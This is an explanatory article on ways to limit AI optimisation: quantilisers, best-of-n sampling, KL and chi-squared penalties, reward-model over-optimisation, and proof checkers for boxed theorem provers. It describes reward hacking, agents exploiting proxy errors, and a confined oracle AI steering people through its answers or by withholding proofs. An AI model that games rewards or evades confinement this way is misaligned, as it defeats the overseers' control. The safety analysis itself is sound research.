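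The quantilisers got a better true reward than the maximising agent in all three games, but they did somewhat worse than the imitator in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. A quantiliser clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper with q = 0.01, and larger values of q barely helped there. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the maximiser but not of the imitator.

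Video Pinball is also the only one of the three games the theorem covers, because its hidden reward can never be positive. The theorem describes an exact quantiliser that knows the whole base distribution, but Carey's networks had to approximate one from samples. At q = 0.01, the networks would have about 38 demonstrations left to copy in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, which may be too few in the smaller sets. Carey's account of the method gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but his results include 0.1 and 0.01. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't reliably raise even the explicit reward, so the networks were probably not quantilising very well.

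Hopper also differs in that leaning forward was correlated with better performance among the human players, so the demonstrations with the highest explicit reward really were better. One would expect a quantiliser to be useful in this case, because the proxy is a good guide within the range of ordinary behaviour and misleads only outside it.

There is no established way to build a quantiliser, though copying a handful of the best demonstrations is a crude one. A contributor to a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantiliser an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than a practical one. Developers do use a closely related method, which is to draw many samples and take the best (section 4).

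A more recent approach still guards against the worst case but drops the quantiliser's random choice. The algorithm in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) estimates how often the agent is in each situation, works out the worst true reward compatible with the proxy, adjusts the agent to do better under that reward, and repeats. Training provably approaches a point where small adjustments stop helping, though that point may not be the best available policy.

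### Where a trusted distribution comes from

The bound depends on the base distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted one would come from. Records of human behaviour are the natural source. If people almost never fight cancer by spreading another fatal disease, a quantiliser will rarely do it either, even if a carelessly designed score ranks that plan first.

For a new task, though, there may be no records. A language model trained on human writing could instead predict what a capable and well-meaning person would do. But it might imitate someone who only claims to be well-meaning, or an AI pretending to be such a person. If the resulting outputs score well, a small q makes them more likely to be chosen. Suppose people cause some disaster once in a million attempts and the model produces it once in 10,000. At q = 0.01, the quantiliser could then cause the disaster as often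 as once in 100 attempts. If the model matched the human rate, the limit would be once in 10,000.

Mistakes of this size are also hard to detect. To be 95% confident that a disaster is rarer than one in a million, the designers would need about three million independent samples without one.

A uniform distribution, which makes every option equally likely, needs no records. But then no option counts as unusual, so nothing steers a quantiliser away from strange plans. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), discusses such quantilisers, and his power-seeking theorem with Tadepalli covers them (section 2).

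### Good options that people rarely choose

The cap applies to good options as well as bad ones. If one plan in a million in the base distribution would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. To choose such a plan half the time, it would need a q of two in a million or less. With q that low, a disaster with the same base probability could also happen half the time.

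Arbital raises this problem for the long run. If a good future is very improbable as things stand, a quantiliser would probably choose policies that fall short of it. The same goes for a pivotal act (section 1). A quantiliser looks much better suited to jobs that people already do reasonably well, where performing like a person on a very good day is enough.

Taylor suggested a partial solution, which she called targeted impact. The designers would name an area in which the quantiliser has to keep its impact low, and leave it unrestricted elsewhere. MIRI says that this might bring much of the benefit of maximising without a proportional rise in harm. The designers would still have to work out which areas are dangerous.

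### Many steps

The factor of 1/q applies to one random choice, but most tasks take many decisions. If an agent quantilises separately at each of n steps, a sequence of actions can become up to 1/qⁿ times as likely as in the base distribution. Even at the very mild setting of q = 0.5, 20 steps give a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. A sequence that people would produce once in a million attempts could then become almost certain.

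The agent could instead make one draw from a distribution over complete plans. Suppose it plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and wins that many points, and the base distribution is uniform. If it quantilises each game separately with q = 1/8, both numbers are at least 0.875. It wins 1.875 points on average, but each pair it might pick is 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it quantilises the pair as a whole with the same q, it picks at random among pairs that add up to at least 1.5. It then wins about 1.67 points on average, and no pair is more than 8 times as likely as under the base distribution.

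If each step did its own harm and the total were the sum, separate draws would raise the expected harm of each step, and so of the total, by a factor of at most 1/q. Taylor's counterexample is an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution that tosses a fair coin. Unknown to anyone, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. A certain pattern of trades would write and launch a hostile AI. No single trade in that pattern is more than twice as likely as it would be under a coin toss, so a limit of 2 on each step doesn't rule the pattern out. An agent quantilising each minute's profit would have no reason to produce the pattern, but the guarantee was supposed to hold without relying on what the agent has reason to do.

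Drawing from complete plans avoids this, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. A compromise exists for tasks with a limited number of states, where the hidden harm is a penalty attached to each state. Each state has a ratio of how often the agent is in it to how often the base policy would be. The agent maximises its score minus an amount proportional to the largest of these ratios. If the agent has an accurate model of how its actions lead from state to state, a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The compromise is impractical in the trading example because the harm depends on the whole file. Every possible file would need its own state, and there are 2 to the power of a million possible files.

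### A maximiser with a short message

Another objection is that a quantiliser with q = 2⁻ⁿ scores as well as a perfect maximiser whose plan has to fit into n bits, give or take a constant number of bits. If so, quantilising is little more than a version of an older idea, restricting an AI's output, which many people at MIRI already thought inadequate.

The maximiser does at least as well. Suppose a computer program generates a fixed list of plans that is a fair sample of the base distribution. About one plan in 2ⁿ belongs to the best fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so the list almost certainly includes one of these by the time it is a few times 2ⁿ entries long. A maximiser can send that plan's position, which takes about n bits, along with a short instruction to generate the list and carry out the plan at that position.

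Conversely, suppose the base distribution gives every n-bit message a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ/c, for some constant c. The options that score at least as well as the best n-bit message then have a total probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ/c, so a quantiliser with q = 2⁻ⁿ/c always picks one of them.

The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, and it shows that a setting that seems mild may not be. Choosing at random from the top millionth of options applies about 20 bits of selection, slightly more than the information in four random letters. If a short message can point to a powerful program, 20 bits may be enough to specify one.

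But the second half of the argument works only if the base distribution favours short programs. People don't choose their actions that way, and a plan that takes 20 bits to describe may be one that no person would carry out. The equivalence is also only in scores. The maximiser always picks the same plan, so an adversary who knows the rule can put all the harm on that plan. The quantiliser prevents this by choosing at random. The objection is therefore strong against a quantiliser that draws from all possible programs and fairly weak against one that draws from human behaviour.

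### Why it doesn't simply become a maximiser

A satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser (section 2). MIRI points out that maximising may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilise. For a quantiliser, "build a maximiser and let it decide" is one more option in the base distribution. It would probably score very well, so the quantiliser would keep it, but like every other option it could become at most 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. If one in a million plans drawn from the base distribution involves building a maximiser, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of building one on each draw.

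Arbital explains the difference in terms of the adversary, which can make any outcome terrible if it was very improbable to begin with. The agent therefore does best to spread its probability over a range of good outcomes. Handing control to a maximiser would narrow the future to one outcome, so a quantiliser has a reason to avoid doing so even when it would score very highly.

Demski and Garrabrant, however, doubt that quantilisers are reflectively stable, because a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds another agent. Their doubt is compatible with the cap, which makes a switch to maximising rare only if the switch is rare in the base distribution. A quantiliser that imitates house painters would hardly ever build a maximiser, but one that imitates software engineers might do so quite often, since training a program to get the highest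 possible score is a normal part of their work.

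## Best-of-n sampling and closeness penalties in language models

Developers of language models usually optimise against a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores each new answer. The score is a proxy, so developers have to decide how strongly to optimise for it. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. The other common method is to train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. That starting model, called the base model, is the base distribution in both methods.

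### A limit on every answer

An answer can win only if it is one of the drafts. If the base model gives answer a with probability D(a), then at least one of n independent drafts is a with probability at most n × D(a). So the probability Q(a) that best-of-n returns it also has this limit:

Q(a) ≤ n × D(a)

This is the quantiliser's limit with q = 1/n (section 3).

Best-of-n sampling and quantilisation still differ slightly. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe each answer by its percentile u, the share of the base model's answers that score lower. Best-of-n multiplies the probability density at u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 100, the factor is 100 at the top, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 multiplies everything in the top 1% by 100 and drops the rest. Best-of-100 picks from the top 1%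 only 63% of the time, so its average score is a little lower under the same limit. However, it requires only drafts and scores.

Researchers usually measure the overall change in a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q‖D) = Σ Q(a) ln(Q(a)/D(a))

This is the average, over the answers the new system gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely each one has become. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n, the logarithm of the factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n among the winning answers, which gives:

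KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. The formula is exact when no two drafts tie and an upper bound otherwise. For example, a model that always gives the same answer has a divergence of zero however many drafts it writes.

### A limit on the average only

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a chatbot on people's preferences, developers look for the model π that maximises:

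average score − β × KL(π‖D)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its score r(a), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π\*(a) = D(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / Z

Replacing r(a) in the objective with this formula gives β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π\*). The first term is fixed and the KL divergence is smallest when π = π\*, so the objective is highest there. Computing Z would require a sum over every possible answer, so in practice training only approximates π\*.

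Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely, but a closeness penalty sets no such limit. Suppose the penalty coefficient β is 1, ordinary answers all score 0, and the reward model mistakenly gives 13 to one bad answer with a base probability of one in a million. That answer's weight becomes 0.000001 × e¹³ ≈ 0.44, against about 1 for all other answers combined, so the optimal model gives the bad answer 0.44/1.44 ≈ 31% of the time. The optimal model's divergence from the base model is about 3.6 nats, the same as for best-of-100, which would give the bad answer at most 0.01% of the time.

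The penalty allows this because it averages logarithms. Making an answer 300,000 times as likely raises the logarithm of its probability by only about 12.6, and this increase enters the average only in the 31% of cases where the model gives that answer. If all scores lie within a fixed range, an answer's probability can't grow by a factor of more than e^(range/β), but in this example that limit would be about 440,000.

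### Over-optimisation

Even with a limit on every answer, a harder search can make the answers worse. Suppose an answer's true value equals its percentile, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% by score are worthless. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| Drafts (n) | Winners from the worthless 5% | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.32 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01 |

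The n-fold limit still holds, but it is no protection against an error this common. A hundred times 5% is more than 100%.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured curves of this shape on models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its score, which they called the gold score, decided the winner in 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these pairs to act as proxies, optimised answers against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

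- best-of-n: gold score = d(A − B × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(A − B × log d)

A reflects the early gain, and B reflects how fast it disappears. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = A/2B and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose that formula based on experiments with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 drafts, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the original model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, because each training step starts from the previous step's model while best-of-n always searches around the original. The same divergence in nats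 therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

Surprisingly, the explicit KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It fits the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 experiment as its closest forerunner, but notes that that experiment gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

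### When the errors have heavy tails

Whether a KL penalty can work depends partly on how often the score has very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as true value plus an error. The error has a heavy tail if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if this tail is heavy enough to make the score heavy-tailed too, some model gets an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence from the base model, with almost no gain in true value.

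The proof relies on making huge errors slightly more common. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t², which is a heavy tail. Raising the probability of an error above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the average score but increases the KL divergence from the original model by less than 0.0002 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e⁻ᵗ, the same gain would require a divergence of almost 10 nats, and choosing a larger t wouldn't reduce this much.

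The penalty does work if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails. If the true value has no upper bound, it then grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably fails in practice.

In these theorems, "catastrophic" means losing all the benefit, with the true value falling back to the base model's level but not below it. Kwa and colleagues also prove a similar result for a system that picks at random among answers scoring above a threshold, as a quantiliser does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the true value back to the base average. So a limit on each answer can contain hidden harm without making the selection useful.

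They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Some tests on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings of text that would get undeservedly high scores from the larger reward model. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence from the original model by more than 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find the bad models it describes, and capping the score rules them out.

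### When the base model only imitates people

A penalty is also only as good as the model it keeps the system close to. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that developers trust certain people, whereas the base model predicts what people do. A careful predictor in an unfamiliar situation can't rule much out, so it gives some probability to acts that those people would never commit. If it gives one such act a probability of one in a thousand, a system that copies it exactly has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the trusted people, because their probability of committing that act is zero.

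Their main theorem is about an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then predicts whatever behaviour gets a near-maximal reward. Evidence from before the event can't distinguish the two, so if the second hypothesis's program is Δ bits longer, its weight is still at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward almost without restraint, with a total closeness penalty of about Δ bits. This penalty is small when the event and the goal are simple to describe. More data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before continue to occur.

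Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model that served as the base model and also played a student in a conversation. They trained an agent to play the teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. They set a fixed limit on the agent's total divergence from the base model over the whole conversation, which is stricter than the usual penalty.

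With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program that rated sentiment gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5 out of 1. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can completely adopt any behaviour that the base model shows in one conversation in e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often. Most of the agent's divergence from the base model came in the first few turns, after which the base model also assigned a higher probability to silence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed the same or rose, so a small divergence per word is not reassuring.

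The experiment supports only part of the argument. Silence was a simple strategy, but not because it maximised reward, and the theorem's ideal predictor is very different from a neural network. Best-of-n also relies on the base model, but it would limit this error better because it can make a behaviour at most n times as likely. If it chose among complete conversations with n = 100, it could raise a behaviour seen in one conversation in 22,000 to at most one in 220.

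Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. If the plausible hypotheses include the true description of people's behaviour, any limit on a system's divergence from this predictor also holds for its divergence from that behaviour. Nobody knows how to compute the predictor for a language model, so the remedy remains untested.

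### Charging more for rare answers

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence. It averages the ratio of probabilities instead of the logarithm of that ratio:

χ² = Σ Q(a) × (Q(a)/D(a)) − 1

For best-of-n this equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or about 49 at n = 100. The model that gives the bad answer 31% of the time has the same KL divergence as best-of-100, but its χ² is about 94,000. The next table takes the loosest limit of each kind that best-of-100 would meet, and shows how common each one lets a one-in-a-million answer become:

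| Limit | Highest probability of the answer |
| --- | --- |
| At most 100 times the base probability | 0.01% |
| χ² of at most 49 | 0.7% |
| KL of at most 3.6 nats | 31% |

Chi-squared also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the base model's ordinary behaviour, and measure both gains in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

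Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy scores follow a normal distribution. Best-of-4 then guarantees a true gain of 0.44 standard deviations, best-of-16 guarantees only 0.19, and best-of-32 guarantees no gain. The real gain may be much larger, since these figures are the worst case consistent with the correlation. But if developers have only this guarantee to rely on, a fairly good proxy justifies only a weak search.

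Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties in five settings. For a language model, the median true reward was 16.37 for the base model, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs (0.27), so this is only weak evidence that chi-squared is better, although its results also varied less between runs.

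The choice of what to compare made a bigger difference. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy counted the cost of insulin, and the true reward measured the patient's health. Giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences from the base policy in the choice of action left the true reward slightly below the base policy's −72,600. Penalising differences in how often each combination of patient condition and action occurred raised it to −47,600 with chi-squared and −48,900 with KL. These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which would be harder to find for developers who can't observe the true reward.

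### Choosing when to stop

Khalaf and colleagues try to find the peak of the over-optimisation curve directly. They prove that as n grows, the average true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point. The theorem allows the reward to rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, although they describe the rise and fall as inevitable in their abstract.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and calculates the n at which further selection stops helping. The true scores might come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use every time. HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, an earlier method that draws n answers and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores.

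In one test, they used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5%. Tuned soft best-of-n got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once there were about 50 drafts. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on preferences with 25% label noise and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning reached the peak in true reward when there was one. When the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was to use the base model unchanged.

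Their analysis replaces each score with its percentile, which also fixes the problem with the KL penalty. However high a score is, it then counts only as the top rank. When β is small, π\* can make no answer more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the original model. With β = 0.01 the limit is about 100, similar to the limit for best-of-100.

According to Khalaf and colleagues, Audrey Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that best-of-n exploits errors in the score when n is large, a problem called reward hacking. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n can still go wrong when the aim is only to win comparisons against another answer. It offers a variant that provably avoids this without losing statistical efficiency, but says the variant may be too cautious in practice.

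Too much caution can make a method useless. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies a pessimistic rule that gives each answer the lowest score it gets from any reward function consistent with the data. In one example, both candidate answers score 0, so the rule can't return a good one. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) takes the less drastic approach of calibrating the weights in an ensemble. It reports less reward hacking on mathematics and questions about images, without a loss of alignment performance.

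### Is a weaker search worth its cost?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Shah and colleagues didn't expect satisficers and quantilisers to be cost-effective, because such designs limit all of an agent's planning, useful or not. They gave no measurements to support this judgement, and acknowledged that most of the methods they discussed for limiting optimisation were untested in frontier systems.

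This is too pessimistic as a general claim about limits on optimisation. When a proxy fails only at its highest scores, stopping early improves the result. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test, training without a penalty made the model far worse, while training with either penalty made it slightly better. Best-of-n and KL penalties became standard tools because they improve ordinary performance.

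There is little to gain from limiting the search when the score is reliable, as when a computer can check a formal proof exactly. Best-of-n also takes a lot of computation when n is large. For a 50% chance of finding a solution that appears once in a million drafts, it would need about 690,000 drafts.

It is also more convincing for the severe harms that DeepMind had in mind. Developers who tune n for the best average result are correcting errors common enough to appear in their sample. A few thousand test answers will almost never include a one-in-a-million disaster, so the tuned n could be far too high to keep such disasters rare. Guarding against them would probably require a smaller n, and developers would have to give up measurable performance to prevent harm they have never seen. DeepMind was more hopeful about limiting how far ahead an agent plans (section 6).

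## A theorem prover behind a proof checker

Designers use best-of-n sampling and closeness penalties to limit a search because its score may be wrong. When a computer can check every answer exactly, they can leave the search unrestricted and limit its output instead. The clearest case is mathematics, where one program searches for proofs, a much simpler one checks them, and people see only the checker's verdict.

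### How the oracle shrinks

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* reaches this design through a dialogue by Yudkowsky. Alice wants to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, because it seems obviously safer than a genie. Bob replies that "do nothing except answer questions" is itself a goal that the designers might get wrong. He adds that an oracle could do less than a genie to protect the world from other AIs, and he wouldn't accept that loss if the oracle were only 0.01% safer or still 99.9% as hard to build.

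Alice also seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. It runs inside three layers of simulation and is given no information about its hardware or about people. Its answers are a few bits long and arrive at set times. This confinement might fail, but suppose it holds.

Bob then asks what anyone could do with a few bits of output from the AI. Alice says she would describe two policies for getting the world safely through the arrival of powerful AI, and ask which is better. But the answer helps her only if the AI shares her goals. Even when confined to a short answer, an AI with other goals could name the policy more likely to lead to a hostile successor, and she couldn't tell from the answer.

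In Alice's last version, people choose a theorem in advance. The AI submits a proof of it from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard foundation for mathematics. A verifier reads the proof and outputs 1 or 0, and then thermite destroys the verifier. Nobody sees the proof. Bob grants that the complete system "might actually work", but says it is now useless.

### Why people can trust the checker

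A formal proof is a finite list of lines. Every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and the last line is the theorem. Suppose the axioms are A, "if A then B" and "if B then C", and the theorem is C. The only rule is that X and "if X then Y" together give Y. The proof is:

1. A (axiom)
2. If A then B (axiom)
3. B (from 1 and 2)
4. If B then C (axiom)
5. C (from 3 and 4)

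The checker only compares symbols, so it doesn't need to represent what A means or why the prover used these steps. If line 3 were "C" instead, the rule couldn't produce it from the lines above, so the checker would reject the proof.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. With ten possible moves at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ candidate proofs of 50 lines, but the checker examines only the 50 lines it is given. The prover can therefore be an enormous neural network that nobody understands. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People have to understand that code, but not the prover or even the proof.

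If a proof checker is correct, any proof it accepts shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, even if a hostile AI wrote the proof. Searching harder therefore can't turn up a bad proof that passes. A bug in the checker would break this guarantee, which is why it is kept small. A learned judge such as a reward model offers no such guarantee, because it gives some bad answers high scores and a harder search is more likely to find them (section 7).

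However, only the 1s are trustworthy. A 0 means that no valid proof arrived, which may be because the theorem has no proof, the proof is too hard to find, or the prover withheld it. A commenter on the Arbital page points out that an AI can also cause trouble by sometimes declining to answer. Alice's system is therefore safer for answering a single question than for answering many. The prover controls at most one bit when there is one theorem, but with 20 provable theorems it could produce any of 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of 1s and 0s by choosing which proofs to submit.

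### Anything that is quick to check

The same arrangement works for any problem whose solutions are quick to verify, a class that computer scientists call NP. Factoring is an example. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes a single multiplication.

The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Take this one:

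(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

Making x and z true and y false satisfies all three brackets. A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of values, but checking one takes only a single pass through the formula.

Another comment describes Alice's box as equivalent to a good SAT solver, up to a constant factor. This is because a formula can describe every step of the checker as it reads a proof of, say, a million symbols, with the symbols as the unknowns. Values that satisfy the formula give a valid proof. Conversely, "this formula has a solution" is a theorem, and a prover can prove it by giving the solution.

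People often need the solution itself, not just proof that one exists. They could get it from yes-or-no answers by asking whether any solution starts with 1, or with 0, and then repeating the question for each later position. But this gives the prover more influence. If a problem has a million valid solutions, the prover has about 20 bits of choice between them. The checker tests only the properties that someone specified, so a circuit design could meet every requirement and still contain something harmful.

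Alice could remove that choice by insisting on the first solution in numerical order. For each position, the prover would have to supply either a solution with a 0 there or a proof that none exists. Only one answer could pass, so a hostile prover could only stop answering. However, the proofs that no solution exists might be impractically long.

### The charge of uselessness

Alice suggests asking whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Bob asks how that would save the world. Alice says the box might advance mathematics further than people could in two hundred years, but Bob still considers this one more contribution to a large pool, not a pivotal act (section 1).

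He also doubts that it would help MIRI much. If mathematicians had had the box from the start, some fields would be decades ahead, but MIRI's would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. Its researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove, and most of their work is thinking up the theorems. When Alice proposes that the AI suggest theorems too, such as a framework for a new AI with a proof of some property, Bob withdraws his approval because a hostile prover could hide a trap in the framework and influence how people build later AIs.

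AI systems have since proved many theorems, so there is now some evidence for judging the charge. Much of it comes from Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Lean's core program, called the kernel, checks each step of a proof.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learns by attempting proofs in Lean, where the checker provides the reward. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems and a companion geometry program solved a fourth, which together reached the standard of a silver medal. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand, so people set the theorems in advance, as in Alice's final design.

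With language models, the method then moved from competitions to research. Because these models reason well but unreliably, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues have them write proofs in languages like Lean in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They describe their work as the first large-scale test of this approach on open problems.

Without a formal proof, somebody has to read the argument to check it. In February, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August it announced solutions to ten other problems, each open for at least a decade, and released Lean proofs of all ten. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Quartz (2026) reported that these proofs did not use it anywhere.

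### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had posed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. The average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech et al. very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

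About 42% of the main results have complete Lean proofs. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for new mathematics. A checker would have caught the sign error in any faithful formal version of the argument.

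Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Michael Douglas of Harvard University called the release the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

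Other mathematicians had trouble with the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

A Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement, because somebody has to translate the theorem into Lean, and the kernel can't check whether the translation matches what the mathematician meant. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

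OpenAI's best-known result has a related problem. In September the company published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

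Experts therefore still review results that have passed the checker. In late October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long solving SAT problems must take. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that OpenAI formalised the proof in Lean within a day, and that three computer scientists will lead an independent review. OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it.

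"Useless" now looks much too strong. A machine that only confirmed theorems could have settled well over a hundred research questions from the October release alone, if the formal statements are right. The Navier-Stokes mismatch wouldn't affect such a machine, because the mismatch is between the proof and the paper, and nobody would see the paper.

Still, OpenAI's model differs from Alice's box. OpenAI published whole arguments, which mathematicians want to read and build on, and they couldn't have done that with a single bit. Several mathematicians also suspect the model poses some of its own problems, because the questions are so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. If they are right, the model is closer to the version Bob rejected, in which the AI chooses the theorems. None of these results comes near the pivotal act Bob demanded, so his charge holds up, but only for readers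 who share that demand.

### From theorems to actions

Most useful work changes something outside the computer, and the axioms of set theory don't predict what a plan will do to a city or a patient. Dalrymple and colleagues try to fill this gap. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, wrote the paper with sixteen others, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe AI, in their terms, comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

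- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

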